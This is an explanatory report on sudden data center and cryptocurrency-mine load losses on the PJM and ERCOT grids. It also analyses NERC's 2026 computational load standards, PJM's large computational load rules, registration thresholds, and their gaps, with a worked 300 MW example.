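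A loss of about 1,500 MW moved frequency five times as far in Texas as in the East, because Texas has its own, much smaller synchronized network. A transfer that PJM could absorb might be dangerous in Texas.

### Events in Texas and elsewhere

ERCOT has recorded more events than PJM, though most were much smaller. Gravois counted 13 sudden load losses after faults from 2020 through 2023, eight of them involving a single industrial site on the coast. A separate search for drops of more than 100 MW found 24 between November 2023 and the spring of 2025, all at cryptocurrency mines. The largest, in May 2024, removed 432 MW. In four cases, the fault put the line supplying the mines out of service, so the sites could not have stayed connected.

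Mines in the same part of Texas reacted very differently to similar voltage sags. Three mines in far West Texas lost all their demand during several single-phase faults. In Central Texas, groups of mines lost between 17% and 67% of their demand, and three-phase faults caused the largest proportional losses. Gravois suggested that differences in the sites' protection settings and electrical design could explain the variation. The events were hard to analyze because ERCOT had no formal process for requesting information from the owners.

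By mid-2026, ERCOT had identified at least 26 events since 2023, according to the Miami Herald. That is only two more than the earlier count of 24, but ERCOT's later lists leave out sites that lost their own supply line, and the two counts may differ in other ways. In its 2026 reliability report, NERC found no sign that the Texas problem was improving.

Possible load losses in Texas have grown faster than recorded ones. In May 2025, Gravois estimated that a three-phase fault in far West Texas could remove 1,000 MW or more. A year later, ERCOT used simulations to identify four groups of large users that could each drop more than 5,000 MW under certain faults. Those results came from a review of about 20 GW of customers seeking to connect, so they reflect the risk from planned sites more than from existing ones.

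Smaller losses have occurred elsewhere. Eric Meier of ERCOT compiled a list of events for the CIGRE US National Committee (2025), an engineering association. It includes three in Ireland, the largest involving 321 MW of data center demand, and two faults on the system of the US utility AEP that tripped data centers of 68 and 80 MW.

NERC keeps the broadest tally of these losses. Its *Large Load Interconnection, Study, Commissioning, and Operations* (September 2025) reported multiple losses above 1,000 MW, most of them in 2024 or 2025. According to the American Public Power Association, NERC later counted two data center losses above 1,000 MW during 2025 and many more above 100 MW. Adding the Virginia events of July 2024 and July 2026 gives at least four data center losses above 1,000 MW in about two years. PJM names only the February transfer as a similar event in 2025, so the other loss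 that year may have occurred outside its region.

### How close the grid came to trouble

PJM's descriptions of July 22 became more cautious. In August, PJM reported that the grid "did not experience significant reliability impacts" but noted large swings in voltage and frequency. In September, PJM (2026) gave a weaker assurance, that there had been no "unresolvable reliability impacts". The November announcement described effects on voltage, frequency, power flows and generators across the Eastern Interconnection. It called the events "safely managed" but presented the new rules as a way to reduce the risk of "destabilizing disconnections".

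The August and November statements are consistent, because a grid can handle one event safely and still be at risk from a larger one. The measurements support PJM's August account of the outcome, because frequency rose by less than a tenth of a hertz and PJM recovered in less than a third of the time NERC allows. They do not show that a larger transfer would be equally manageable. PJM also had a reason to emphasize the danger in November, when it was asking FERC to approve its proposal.

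The East seems to have a fair margin on frequency alone. The two Virginia events suggest that frequency would rise by about 0.24 to 0.31 Hz if all 10 GW of PJM's existing LCL left the grid at once. That is similar to or somewhat larger than the rise in Texas in 2022, when a small amount of generation tripped. A single fault is unlikely to reach all of those sites because they are spread across PJM's region. But the margin would be smaller on a mild spring night than on a July morning, because fewer power plants would be running and more of them would be near minimum output.

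Local voltage is a more immediate concern. According to PJM, high voltage from the first loss in July caused a second group of data centers to disconnect, which increased the size of the transfer by more than a third. Dominion's log shows that operators had only 67 seconds between the two losses, and most of the capacitor and reactor switching came after the second. Adding more data centers to the same area would increase both the first voltage rise and the amount of load exposed to it.

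## Which facilities the rules would cover

NERC and PJM both propose to regulate computational loads of 50 MW or more that connect at 100 kilovolts (kV) or above. NERC identifies a computational load by what the site contains, while PJM uses how the site's equipment draws power. An ordinary large data center meets both definitions. It is harder to tell whether the rules would cover factories, shared campuses and sites on lower-voltage lines.

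The NERC wording discussed here comes from its August draft. According to Walton, the two thresholds had not changed when the standards passed their final ballot in October. The PJM wording comes from a September 1 draft that PJM labeled as subject to revision. PJM's November proposal kept the 50 MW figure, but other details of the tariff language may differ.

### NERC's definition of a site

NERC registers organizations, not buildings, so its draft first defines a Computational Load Site and then the organizations responsible for it. According to Brinckman (2026), in *NERC Computational Load Standards*, a site is "one or more buildings, structures, or installations at a single location" that meets two conditions:

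- It primarily contains information technology infrastructure for one of four purposes: producing and running software, training and deploying AI, mining cryptocurrency, or other computing at a data center.
- It receives its power through electrical equipment connected to the bulk power system, NERC's term for the high-voltage grid.

The listed purposes cover almost any server, so the definition excludes other businesses mainly through the word "primarily." A hospital or university may have a large server room, but neither consists mainly of computing equipment. The definition sets no percentage and does not specify whether to compare floor space, equipment or electricity use.

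The size and voltage conditions for registration are separate from the definition of a Computational Load Site. The site's "total connected Load" must be at least 50 MW, and the equipment that supplies it must connect at 100 kV or more, through one or more points of connection. A 10 MW data center can therefore be a Computational Load Site without its owner having to register, and NERC could change the registration threshold without rewriting the definition.

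Each site can have two registered organizations. The Computational Load Owner "owns and maintains" the site, and the Computational Load Operator operates it. A company that runs its own data center would be both. Broadly, the owner would supply engineering data and the operator would communicate with grid control rooms.

### How the criteria changed between April and August

NERC's first proposal, on April 1, had a single registered function, the Computational Load Entity. It covered both the end users of computing equipment and the companies that host them. ERCOT (2026) summarized the three tests for registration:

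- The entity was part of a connected load totaling at least 20 MW.
- It connected to the grid at a single point, at 60 kV or more.
- It hosted at least 1 MW of computational load, meaning demand from servers, storage, networking and similar equipment.

The third test was easy to meet. A 25 MW factory with a 1 MW server room would have qualified if it connected at 60 kV, although computing made up only 4% of its demand. NERC justified the criteria by the combined effect and electrical behavior of computational loads, but neither reason applies much to such a factory.

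NERC took comments until May 15. On May 4, it issued an alert telling utilities and grid operators to deal with the risks from computational loads. NERC was still using the 20 MW figure then, and listed the April criteria in a footnote to the alert (NERC, 2026). The alert was a Level 3, a type NERC had issued only twice before, according to Climate Solutions Law (2026).

The April criteria worried the industry. The law firm Steptoe, in *NERC Releases Proposed Registration Requirements for Computational Load Customers*, warned data center and cryptocurrency companies about the burden of complying with NERC's standards and a "substantial" risk of enforcement by FERC. Uptime Institute (2026), which certifies data center designs, commented on the related question of which changes to a site should trigger a new engineering study. It urged NERC to judge changes at the point where the site connects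 to the grid, because the power equipment there has well-defined characteristics, rather than by the computing hardware and software inside, which change more often and may belong to someone else.

On August 19, NERC published revised criteria, which it described as a response to the comments (NERC, 2026). The revision replaced the single entity with an owner and an operator and raised the thresholds to 50 MW and 100 kV. Ampyx Cyber's *NERC Computational Load Registration* (2026) points out that NERC also moved the description of what counts as computing into the definition of a site. The factory with the 1 MW server room would no longer qualify.

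Brinckman explains the choice of 50 MW with figures from NERC's alerts and from Aterio, an energy data company. Those figures show 41,827 MW of active data center load and 37,675 MW of expected additions by the end of 2027, for a total of 79,502 MW. A threshold of 50 MW and 100 kV would cover 68,228 MW, or 86% of the total. Raising the size threshold to 75 MW would reduce the share to 80%.

These figures are a reason not to raise the threshold above 50 MW, but they give little reason to abandon 20 MW because they do not include the share that the April criteria would have captured. They show only that the lower threshold could have added at most 11,274 MW, the amount that the August criteria leave out.

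### PJM's definition and the Texas threshold

In its September draft, PJM (2026) defines a Large Computational Load (LCL) as load facilities, "including data centers and other computational facilities", that meet three conditions. Their demand must be "substantially supplied through power electronic conversion equipment", they must connect to the transmission system at 100 kV or more, and they must total at least 50 MW. The law firm White & Case notes that PJM already used the 50 MW figure to define large load additions.

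Power electronic conversion equipment includes the rectifiers and inverters in a UPS and the power supplies in a server. PJM's test therefore focuses on the equipment that makes data centers sensitive to voltage sags, without requiring anyone to establish what the computers are doing. But "including" normally introduces examples, not a complete list, so the definition, read literally, could also apply to an aluminum smelter or a hydrogen electrolysis plant, since both run on rectified current. The name "Large Computational Load" suggests that PJM did not intend this.

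Texas uses a higher size threshold. In May 2025, state regulators approved a rule that defines a large load as one or more facilities at a single site with a combined peak demand of at least 75 MW. A state law set the same threshold a month later. Neither the rule nor the law is limited to computing. In November 2025, ERCOT proposed ride-through rules for a narrower group, "Large Electronic Loads", in which at least half of the site's demand comes from power electronics, specifically computing.

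| Criteria | Minimum size | Minimum voltage | Computing test |
|---|---|---|---|
| NERC, April 2026 | 20 MW | 60 kV | At least 1 MW of computing |
| NERC, August 2026 | 50 MW | 100 kV | Site primarily contains computing infrastructure |
| PJM, September 2026 draft | 50 MW | 100 kV | Demand substantially supplied through power electronics |
| ERCOT, November 2025 proposal | 75 MW | None | At least 50% of demand from computing electronics |

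NERC's standards also apply in Texas, so a 60 MW data center there might have to register with NERC even though it is too small for ERCOT's rules.

Patrick Gravois of ERCOT told NERC's February conference that developers in Texas had objected to ERCOT singling out electronic loads instead of covering every large load. He answered that data centers and cryptocurrency mines were growing fastest and were generally more sensitive to voltage, and that ERCOT intended to propose rules for other large loads later. Some evidence supported the developers. In the West Texas event of December 2022, oil and gas sites lost more than twice as much load as the large electronic sites did. Gravois also acknowledged that some industrial sites with variable-frequency drives are just as sensitive, and one such site accounted for three of the events on ERCOT's list. NERC and PJM could face the same objection,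 especially NERC, whose definition excludes industrial plants no matter how sensitive their motors are.

### Hard cases

If one company owns three 20 MW buildings on one campus, NERC's August criteria clearly count them together as 60 MW at a single location, whether or not they share a grid connection. The April criteria referred instead to a single point of interconnection, which might have let a developer avoid registration by giving each of several small buildings its own connection.

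The answer is less clear if three companies own one building each. The definition of a site does not require common ownership, so the buildings could be one 60 MW site with three owners or three 20 MW sites whose owners need not register. It is also unclear whether buildings on opposite sides of a road form one site, because the definition does not set the boundaries of a "single location". The version in *NERC Computational Load Update* (Meier, 2026) omits that phrase, so even scattered buildings might form one site under it. PJM's draft refers to facilities that "aggregate to" 50 MW but does not specify whether the total is for a campus, a customer or a substation.

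A 49 MW site falls below both thresholds if 49 MW is the right number to compare with them. Engineers usually take "connected load" to mean the combined rating of the equipment at a site, which is normally higher than its peak demand. On that reading, a data center with 60 MW of equipment that never draws more than 49 MW would have to register with NERC. ERCOT avoids the problem by specifying peak demand, but PJM's draft does not specify a measure.

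Under PJM's draft, the rules would also cover an existing facility if a modification takes it to 50 MW or more. NERC's general registry criteria have long allowed its regional bodies to propose registering an organization below a size limit if they can show that it is material to reliability. A 49 MW site on its own is unlikely to meet that test, though one in a dense cluster might.

The case of a 60 MW site served at distribution voltage matters most in northern Virginia. Dominion sets its own requirements for customers above 50 MW, and according to Katelynn Vance's slides for the February conference, their load "is still connected at distribution level". The local lines feeding such a site typically run well under 100 kV, although the substation supplying them connects to the 230 kV grid.

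NERC's wording seems to cover the site. It requires a connection at 100 kV or more for the equipment that supplies the site, not for the site itself, and a utility's substation transformer could be that equipment. The draft standards support this reading, since Meier's summary lists distribution utilities among the organizations that may own a site's main transformer and would then have to record faults there. The same reading could apply to nearly every customer on a distribution network, because nearly all of them ultimately receive power through a transformer on the high-voltage grid, but the 50 MW minimum excludes most of them.

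PJM's wording is narrower, because the LCL itself must be "connected to the Transmission System" at 100 kV or more. A data center on a 34.5 kV feeder could argue that it does not meet this condition. PJM probably does not want to exclude such data centers, because its 10 GW total for existing LCL would be hard to reach without those in northern Virginia. If the filed tariff kept the September wording, the rules might not cover some of the data centers that prompted them unless FERC or PJM clarified it.

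A 100 MW factory with 30 MW of servers would probably fall outside NERC's criteria, because computing is less than half of its demand and the factory therefore does not seem to "primarily" contain computing infrastructure. It would also fall outside ERCOT's 50% test. It would, however, count as a computational load under a proposal from MISO, the grid operator for much of the central United States. *Large loads face reliability requirements under MISO proposal* (Howland, 2026) reports that MISO would classify any load above 50 MW as computational if it includes at least 25 MW of demand from information technology equipment.

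It is unclear whether PJM's test would cover the factory. Thirty percent may or may not count as "substantially", and if the factory's motors run on variable-frequency drives, most of its demand could pass through power electronics but be unrelated to computing.

If the factory had a larger server hall, with 60 MW of servers in a separate building, that building could be a Computational Load Site by itself, since NERC's definition can apply to one building. The factory's owner would then have to register for part of its property. MISO's fixed number of megawatts handles both versions of this case more simply than NERC's "primarily", and it relates more directly to how much computing load the grid could lose.

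In some data centers, a landlord owns the building but the tenants control the servers and UPS. Under NERC's August criteria, the landlord is the natural choice for owner. But the definition requires the owner to both own and maintain the site, and in some buildings the tenants maintain the equipment that controls whether the load leaves the grid. A tenant that runs most of the building might be the operator. If there are ten tenants and the landlord runs only the shared electrical and cooling systems, the landlord might be both owner and operator but have no authority over the UPS settings.

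The single entity in the April version would have included both end users and the companies that host them, so a landlord and many tenants could have been registered for the same load. The August version reduces this duplication but may leave out the company with technical control. Ampyx Cyber, a consultancy, warns in *Computational Load Accountability Mapping, Top 10 Questions* (2026) that different organizations may have authority over ownership, operation, curtailment and AI workloads. A landlord would probably need new lease terms to get the settings from its tenants and stop them from making changes without notice.

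PJM's draft would require the customer that takes transmission service for the load, often a utility, to ensure that the LCL complies. The draft does not assign this duty to a landlord or tenant, so the utility would have to pass the requirement to the landlord, and the landlord to the tenants.

Some data centers connect to a power plant's own equipment instead of to a utility's lines. FERC (2026) uses the term "co-located load" for a customer physically connected to the plant's facilities, on the plant's side of its connection to PJM's transmission system. If such a data center trips, the plant's output suddenly flows onto the grid. This affects the grid much like any other load transfer, even if the data center was drawing little from the grid beforehand.

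PJM clearly intended to include these sites. Under its draft, when an LCL shares a site with a generator or battery, PJM would measure voltage where the generator or battery connects to the grid. NERC's criteria appear to include these sites too, because the power plant's equipment connects the data center to the bulk power system. The draft standards would also have power plant owners set connection requirements for computational loads. Neither set of rules would cover a site with its own generators and no grid connection.

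### Whether 50 MW is low enough

The argument for a lower threshold is that many small sites can react to the same voltage sag. If 20 sites of 40 MW disconnect together, the grid loses as much load as if one 800 MW site had disconnected, yet none of the 20 would have to register or ride through the sag. In comments on its own proposal, ERCOT reported that the risk of cascading outages in Texas depends on the total load in an area that might trip, not the size of each site, and begins when that total exceeds 3,200 MW.

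Passing that level would take 66 sites of 49 MW, or more than 160 sites of 20 MW. Few areas have that many small data centers and no large ones. Small sites are more likely to add to an already serious loss from larger sites. If rules for the larger sites work, small sites will seldom be able to cause a loss of that size on their own.

A lower threshold would also require many more registrations per megawatt. Lowering it from 75 MW to 50 MW adds 4,268 MW of load in Brinckman's figures, or roughly 57 to 85 sites if all of that load is at sites between those two sizes. The remaining 11,274 MW would be about 225 to 560 sites if all of them were between 20 and 50 MW. This is only a rough guide, because some of that load may be at smaller sites or at large ones connected below 100 kV.

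Much of the cost of compliance is the same for a 25 MW site as for a 500 MW site, since each needs fault recorders, computer models, trained staff and regular data updates. An operator with one small site has less revenue to cover that cost. Utilities would have more work too. Kevin Conway of the Western Power Pool, speaking personally at the February conference, described small utilities that are unprepared for large-load requests, including some requests that exceed a utility's entire existing demand.

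These numbers make 50 MW a reasonable starting threshold for national registration. It is less convincing as a permanent threshold for ride-through rules in a dense cluster, because Brinckman's 86% is a national share and could be much lower in an area with many older, smaller data centers. PJM's draft would let transmission owners set stricter limits for LCLs, but those limits wouldn't apply to a 40 MW site, which is not an LCL, and Dominion's own requirements also start at 50 MW. Ride-through standards for the UPS units that small sites buy could cover those sites without registering them.

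## What NERC's proposed standards require

NERC's proposed standards would give grid planners and operators much of the information they lacked during the load transfers of 2024 to 2026. Owners of qualifying sites would have to disclose the settings that make a site disconnect from the grid, and install recorders that show when it does. But none of the standards would require a site to stay connected, so an owner could report that its data center disconnects at the first deep voltage sag, let it do so, and still comply.

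This section describes the duties in the August drafts, mainly as Meier of ERCOT summarized them. Edits before the November filing may have changed some details.

### From alerts to a filing

NERC began with alerts, which it can issue without FERC's approval. A Level 1 alert gives information, a Level 2 alert recommends actions, and a Level 3 alert lists what NERC calls "Essential Actions". Registered organizations must acknowledge Level 2 and Level 3 alerts and report back to NERC, but they do not have to carry out the actions.

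NERC (2025) issued a Level 2 alert on large loads in September 2025 and included a questionnaire. Registered organizations had until September 16 to acknowledge the alert and until January 28, 2026, to report.

NERC then issued its Level 3 alert, *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026), on May 4, 2026. It had shown a draft to trade groups, its technical committee and FERC in April. Recipients had a week to acknowledge the alert and until August 3 to report.

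NERC could send the alert only to registered organizations, which did not include data centers. A utility responding to the alert could ask a data center for its UPS settings, but it had to rely on its own connection rules or contract to get an answer. NERC's *Level 3 Alert* (2026) describes the actions as "also beneficial" to unregistered computational loads and presents the alert as a measure for use until standards exist. NERC also published a voluntary guideline that spring. Texas RE's *Large Loads Reliability Guideline* calls that guideline and the alert a "bridge" to mandatory standards.

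NERC developed the standards through Project 2026-02. PJM's *Project 2026-02 Computational Load* (2026) explains that NERC's registration staff decided which facilities posed a risk and which organizations were responsible for them, while a separate drafting team decided what those organizations had to do. The drafting team planned to finish a first draft on June 1 and a near-final draft on July 16.

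FERC issued its *Order Directing the North American Electric Reliability Corporation to File Reliability Standard(s)* (2026, docket RD26-7-000) on the day the near-final draft was due, so the order probably had little influence on the draft's content. It mainly made NERC's own deadline of December 31 binding. The order did not directly set requirements for data centers (Wilson, Li and Grostefon, 2026, *FERC Orders New Reliability Standards for Data Centers and Other Computational Loads*).

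FERC asked NERC to prioritize near-term measures "capable of reducing identified reliability risks". The first set of standards reduces these risks only indirectly, because disclosure and recording will reduce the risk of a load transfer only if someone uses the information to get a site's settings changed.

### The ballots

NERC opened a 30-day comment period on August 19, shorter than its usual 45 days, and held the first ballots from September 9 to 18. NERC's *Project 2026-02 Computational Loads* (2026) lists five standards and three implementation plans for the vote. Members of the ballot body belong to industry segments, such as transmission owners, generators and large electricity users. A company and its affiliates get one vote per segment, no matter how many data centers they have.

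For a standard to pass, at least three-quarters of the ballot pool must vote, and two-thirds of the vote must be in favor after NERC weights the segments. Patel and Walton reported in mid-October that the standards had passed their final ballot. Under NERC's procedures, a final ballot confirms a text that has not changed in substance since the previous vote. If that previous vote was the one in September, the August drafts are a good guide to what NERC filed.

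The ballot did not cover the registration thresholds, because NERC changes its Rules of Procedure through public comment and a board vote. Companies that objected to the 50 MW threshold could only submit written comments. The board had to adopt both the standards and the new registration rules before NERC could file them in November.

The drafting team tried to reduce opposition by writing as little new language as possible. According to Brinckman, most of the requirements are existing rules for utilities or power plants with terms for computational loads added. This helps utilities, which already know the rules, more than data center companies, most of which have never had to comply with a NERC standard.

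Another possible objection was that an organization could be penalized twice for the same mistake, once under an existing standard and once under a new one. The team addressed this by revising FAC-001 and FAC-002. It addressed regional differences by leaving many technical details to local planners and operators.

### CLO-001-1: connection studies and modeling data

CLO-001-1 covers the period before a site connects and the computer models that planners use afterward. The organizations a data center may connect to (transmission owners, distribution utilities and power plant owners) would have to write connection requirements specifically for computational loads, including how a customer gives notice of a new site or a major change.

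Transmission planners and planning coordinators, the organizations responsible for studying the future grid, would then have to study each new site. PJM is the planning coordinator in its region. The site's owner would have to cooperate with three kinds of study:

- A steady-state study checks whether lines and transformers can carry the new demand while keeping voltage within limits.
- A short-circuit study calculates the current that would flow during a fault, so that engineers can choose suitable breakers and relay settings. One data center fed current back into the fault in July 2026, which is the kind of contribution this study should include.
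- A dynamics study simulates the seconds after a fault, when a load transfer would occur.

An existing site would need a new study if its owner wanted to make a "qualified change". Each planning coordinator would define that term for its own area and publish the definition. Coordinators could adapt the test to local conditions, but the results could be inconsistent. If a company installed the same UPS software update at campuses in Virginia, Georgia and Texas, it might need a study at only one of them. Uptime Institute had asked NERC to judge changes by their effect at the grid connection. The August draft allows coordinators to use that approach but does not require it.

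The modeling requirements would leave planners with less to guess about when a site will disconnect. Planners would specify the data they need, which must include at least:

- the settings and capabilities that determine when the site trips, rides through a disturbance and recovers afterward
- the amount or percentage of information technology equipment
- the expected uses or behavior of that equipment

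The first item should cover UPS voltage thresholds and event counters, though Meier's summary does not name them. A planner who knew that 20 sites on the same part of the grid all counted three sags in one minute could simulate a failed reclosing sequence and estimate how much load would disconnect. The third item could help a planner tell an AI training center, where thousands of servers may pause together, from a site that runs many unrelated programs.

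Owners would have to update the data at least every 13 months. They would also have to send an update after any qualified change, and after commissioning if the finished site differed from the earlier model. These extra updates would not restart the 13-month period. If an owner submitted its regular update in January 2029 and reported a new UPS that June, the next regular update would still be due by February 2030.

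The 13-month schedule comes from NERC's *Reliability Standard MOD-032-1*, an existing rule on modeling data. It requires utilities, power plant owners and several other kinds of organization to submit data, but not the customers who own the load. A utility can report only what it knows about its customer's equipment. CLO-001-1 would move the duty to the data center's owner, who has better access to the equipment's settings unless a tenant controls them.

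The owner would also have to document that the model's adjustable, site-specific values match the design and settings of the installed equipment. NERC calls this model verification. In model validation, by contrast, engineers compare the model's predictions with what the site did during a disturbance. A model whose settings are all correct can still make poor predictions, for example because it leaves out how the UPS and the cooling equipment interact. Meier lists validation among the subjects for a later standard.

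Even a good model may not match a site on a particular day, because an operator can switch a UPS in and out of eco mode. Planners can learn from a yearly update that both modes exist, but not which one the site is using during a storm.

### CLO-002-1: operating data, instructions and communications

CLO-002-1 covers daily operation. It assigns the grid-side duties to three kinds of organization: transmission operators, which run the lines; balancing authorities, which match supply and demand; and reliability coordinators, which oversee a wider area. PJM does all three jobs in its region.

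Each of them would have to write down the data it needs from computational loads to plan the next day's operation and monitor the grid in real time, and owners and operators would have to supply it. Meier's summary does not list particular measurements, but a control room could ask for a site's current demand, its planned maintenance, the share of its load on backup power and the UPS mode it is using. Knowing the UPS mode would fill the gap in the yearly modeling data.

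The quality of the information will therefore depend on what grid operators request. If a grid operator asks only for total demand every few minutes, the site can comply without revealing that its event counter is already at two. Two neighboring grid operators could also ask the same company for different data in different formats.

Computational loads would have to follow Operating Instructions, NERC's term for commands from grid control staff to change or maintain the state of equipment. TOP-001, one of the existing standards the team drew on, excuses an organization from an instruction that it cannot physically carry out or that would be unsafe, damage equipment or break the law. If CLO-002-1 keeps this exception, a data center could refuse an instruction that endangered its staff, but probably not one that was merely expensive to follow.

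Grid operators and site operators would also need a way to speak to each other, such as a telephone line, and a way to detect when it has failed. Site staff would need training before they could receive spoken instructions. Under the existing rule for utilities, the recipient of an instruction repeats it, and the person who gave it confirms that the repetition is correct. This prevents mistakes such as a site reconnecting because it misheard "do not reconnect" as "reconnect".

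A load transfer takes less than a second, so a telephone call cannot stop it. A control room could still call sites afterward to tell them to return in groups, and it might ask them to switch off eco mode before a thunderstorm. During an event, automatic data links or a single call to many sites would work better than individual calls. The 67 seconds between the two losses of load in July 2026 would have been too little time to call dozens of data centers one by one.

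### CLO-003-1: protection settings and recorders

CLO-003-1 would require each owner to establish a process for developing new and revised protection system settings. The corresponding rule for utilities, PRC-027, is meant to make relays on neighboring equipment operate in the intended order during a fault. Data centers have lacked this kind of coordination with the grid, as Savalia argued.

The summary describes a requirement to have a process, but does not set a voltage or time at which the site's protection may operate. It also refers to "Protection System" settings. NERC uses that term for relays and their supporting equipment, so it may not cover the software that switches a UPS to battery power. An owner could coordinate every relay in its substation with the utility's relays, and the whole load could still drop off the grid when the UPS switches to battery.

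The rest of the standard deals with recorders. The drafting team drew on PRC-028, which covers solar farms, wind farms and batteries. CLO-003-1 would require three types of recording:

| Type | Who must provide it | What it records |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence of events | Site owner | When circuit breakers open and close |
| Fault | Owner of the main transformer | Voltage and current on each phase during a fault |
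| Dynamic disturbance | Owner of the main transformer | The slower changes in electrical conditions during and after a disturbance |

The main transformer may belong to the site's owner, the transmission owner, a distribution utility or a power plant. Whoever owns it would have to record conditions on its high-voltage side or at the common point where the site connects to the grid. The owner of a recorder would have to synchronize its clock and supply the recordings on request. If a recorder failed, its owner would have to restore it and submit a plan for correcting the problem.

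Synchronized recordings from each large site would have shown Dominion which data centers left the grid in the earlier Virginia transfers. For the July 2026 event, investigators could have compared when each site's demand fell with the voltage at its connection to determine whether high voltage or another sag triggered the second group.

The recordings would be less useful for explaining what happened inside a site. A double-conversion UPS can move its load to batteries without opening any of the listed circuit breakers. The recorder at the transformer would show demand falling by 300 MW, but not whether a UPS threshold, an event counter or a chiller caused it. An investigator would need the UPS's own log for that, and Meier's summary does not include UPS logs among the required records.

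### The changes to FAC-001 and FAC-002

FAC-001 already requires transmission owners to publish connection requirements for power plants, transmission lines and electricity users' facilities. FAC-002 requires planners to study those connections. Without a change, both standards would apply to data centers alongside CLO-001-1, and a utility that failed to study one connection could violate two standards. The revised versions, FAC-001-5 and FAC-002-5, would exclude Computational Load Sites from their definition of end-user facilities. NERC put both revisions and CLO-001-1 in one implementation plan, which should allow all three to take effect together.

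The exclusion might create a gap for sites below 50 MW, which can meet the definition of a Computational Load Site even though their owners do not have to register. FAC-001 and FAC-002 could then no longer cover a 30 MW data center. The utility might still have to study it under CLO-001-1, but the owner would have no duty under that standard to cooperate. The gap would close if the filed standards limited the exclusion to sites that meet the registration threshold.

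### A 300 MW data center from request to first disturbance

Suppose FERC has approved NERC's standards and a company plans a 300 MW data center in Georgia, where PJM's ride-through rules would not apply. The company will own and run the site, so NERC would register it as both Computational Load Owner and Computational Load Operator. The company will also own the main transformer.

The company asks the local utility for a connection. The utility's published requirements for computational loads specify what information the company must provide. The company sends a model in which the UPS units switch to battery power when voltage stays below 0.7 per unit for 20 milliseconds.

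The planner runs the three studies. In the dynamics study, a fault on a nearby line lowers the site's voltage to 0.5 per unit for 60 milliseconds, and all 300 MW of load disconnects from the grid. The planner therefore finds the problem before construction, when the company can still order different equipment at little extra cost. But CLO-001-1 sets no minimum performance for the planner to enforce. The utility can ask for better settings, but it can require them only if its own connection requirements include a ride-through limit, as Dominion's do.

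The planner should also consider how many other sites would disconnect during the same fault. The standard requires a study of each new connection, but NERC plans to wait until later to require studies of the simultaneous loss of a cluster. A careful planner would study that now, using the data that neighboring owners must already provide.

During commissioning, a contractor changes the UPS threshold to 0.75 per unit. The company sends the planner an updated model and documents that the model's settings match the installed equipment. It also tests its telephone link to the grid's control room, trains its staff to receive instructions and starts sending the operating data the control room specified.

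Eight months later, lightning strikes a nearby line. The protective equipment clears the fault normally, but the site's voltage falls to 0.6 per unit for 60 milliseconds and the UPS units take over. The site's demand drops by 300 MW and returns 15 seconds later, before anyone in the control room can call.

The utility asks for the recordings, and the company supplies the voltage and current at the transformer and a list of any breaker operations, all with synchronized times. This would be the site's first disturbance report under the August drafts. The company does not have to report the event unprompted, explain the cause or propose a remedy. NERC's working group has planned a later standard for those duties.

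The company has complied throughout. It told the planner that the site would disconnect when voltage fell below 0.75 per unit, and the site did. If the company had failed to report the contractor's change, the same recordings could have exposed a violation, because the model would not have matched the equipment. The standards would penalize the company for giving planners the wrong settings, but not for choosing settings that take 300 MW off the grid during a routine fault.

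### Effective dates and penalties

None of these duties will apply until FERC approves the standards. In August, Brinckman estimated that approval would come in the first quarter of 2027, and Meier advised organizations to prepare for implementation to begin that year. FERC has no fixed deadline for ruling on a proposed Reliability Standard.

NERC wrote three implementation plans: one for CLO-001-1 and the two revised standards, one for CLO-002-1, and one for CLO-003-1. Separate plans let it set different dates for different kinds of work. A site can set up a telephone procedure much faster than it can buy recorders and schedule an outage to install them.

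Once the standards take effect, the regional bodies that enforce NERC's rules, such as Texas RE and ReliabilityFirst, will be able to audit data center companies and propose penalties. FERC can review those penalties or enforce a standard itself. The Federal Power Act allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day, and inflation adjustments had raised that maximum above $1.5 million by 2025.

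Actual penalties are usually much smaller. NERC gives each requirement a Violation Risk Factor, which reflects how much a violation could harm the grid, and defines Violation Severity Levels, which reflect how far an organization fell short of the requirement. An owner who submitted a complete model two weeks late would normally face a lower penalty than one who never submitted a model. NERC can also resolve minor violations without a fine if the organization corrects them. The September vote included non-binding polls on both sets of ratings.

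Audits may matter more to a large data center company than the maximum penalty. The company would need records showing when it updated its models, who received training and whether its recorders worked, and a missing record can be a violation even if the equipment performed perfectly.

### Why NERC put ride-through limits second

According to Meier, the drafting team wanted requirements that would "move the needle the most" and that it could finish in 2026. It therefore started with processes that already existed for other parts of the grid, and left out technical details that were still changing or might need to differ by region, such as ride-through limits. A NERC working group was still studying whether to set those limits nationally.

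The group's draft white paper recommended one set of voltage limits for the whole country and separate frequency limits for each synchronized network. The same loss of load changes frequency much more in Texas than in the East, so a frequency limit that suits one network may not suit the other. Voltage sags depend more on how long protective equipment takes to clear a fault, which varies less between networks.

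NERC can enforce its standards only against registered organizations, so registration had to come before any limit. Once owners disclose their settings in the modeling data, NERC can estimate how many existing sites would fail a proposed limit and what it would cost to change them.

PJM's speed weakens the argument that NERC had to wait for this data. PJM published its first proposed limits within about six weeks of the July event and filed a tariff proposal within four months. NERC could also have started from the limits ERCOT had developed, as its working group later recommended. But NERC's rules have to suit every part of the country and win an industry ballot. A dispute over voltage curves in September could have delayed registration and recorders as well, and made the December deadline hard to meet.

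Because of the delay, a developer who orders UPS equipment in early 2027 for a site under construction will not know what national limits the equipment may later have to meet, but will still have to disclose its settings to the utility or grid operator that plans the local grid. The draft request for a ride-through standard calls for different rules and effective dates for sites that are already operating or have signed connection agreements. That would protect owners from expensive changes, but it could also encourage developers to sign agreements before stricter rules apply.

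### The next phase

A new NERC standard starts with a Standard Authorization Request, which describes the problem and the scope of the work. Mali (2026) reports in *Reliability Compliance Update* that the working group's request on disturbance performance was open for comment from August 26 to September 24, 2026. The request would lead to requirements for sites to stay connected during voltage and frequency disturbances and to restore demand after a fault. It also covers how fast frequency may change before a site can disconnect, and how much current a site should draw while voltage is low.

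The drafters would have to decide where to measure the limits, since measuring at the grid connection could produce a different result from measuring at the UPS. They would also have to decide whether cooling equipment must meet the same limits as servers, and how the rules should work when a data center shares a connection with a power plant.

Two other requests are meant to follow by the end of 2026. One would require computational loads to report unexpected disconnections, investigate the causes and develop remedies. It would also require model validation. The other would require planners and grid operators to study what happens when a cluster of sites disconnects from the grid and when it reconnects. Together, the two requests would fill most of the gaps in the 300 MW example. The working group moved one of the subjects forward because of recent events, and its summary of the ride-through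 request cites the July transfer in Virginia.

NERC must send FERC a work plan for this second phase by March 1, 2027. The plan is an informational filing, so it does not need FERC's approval and will not impose any duties on data centers. It should show which standards NERC intends to write, in what order and by when. If the schedule is slow, FERC could use the same power it used in July to order NERC to file a ride-through standard by a particular date.

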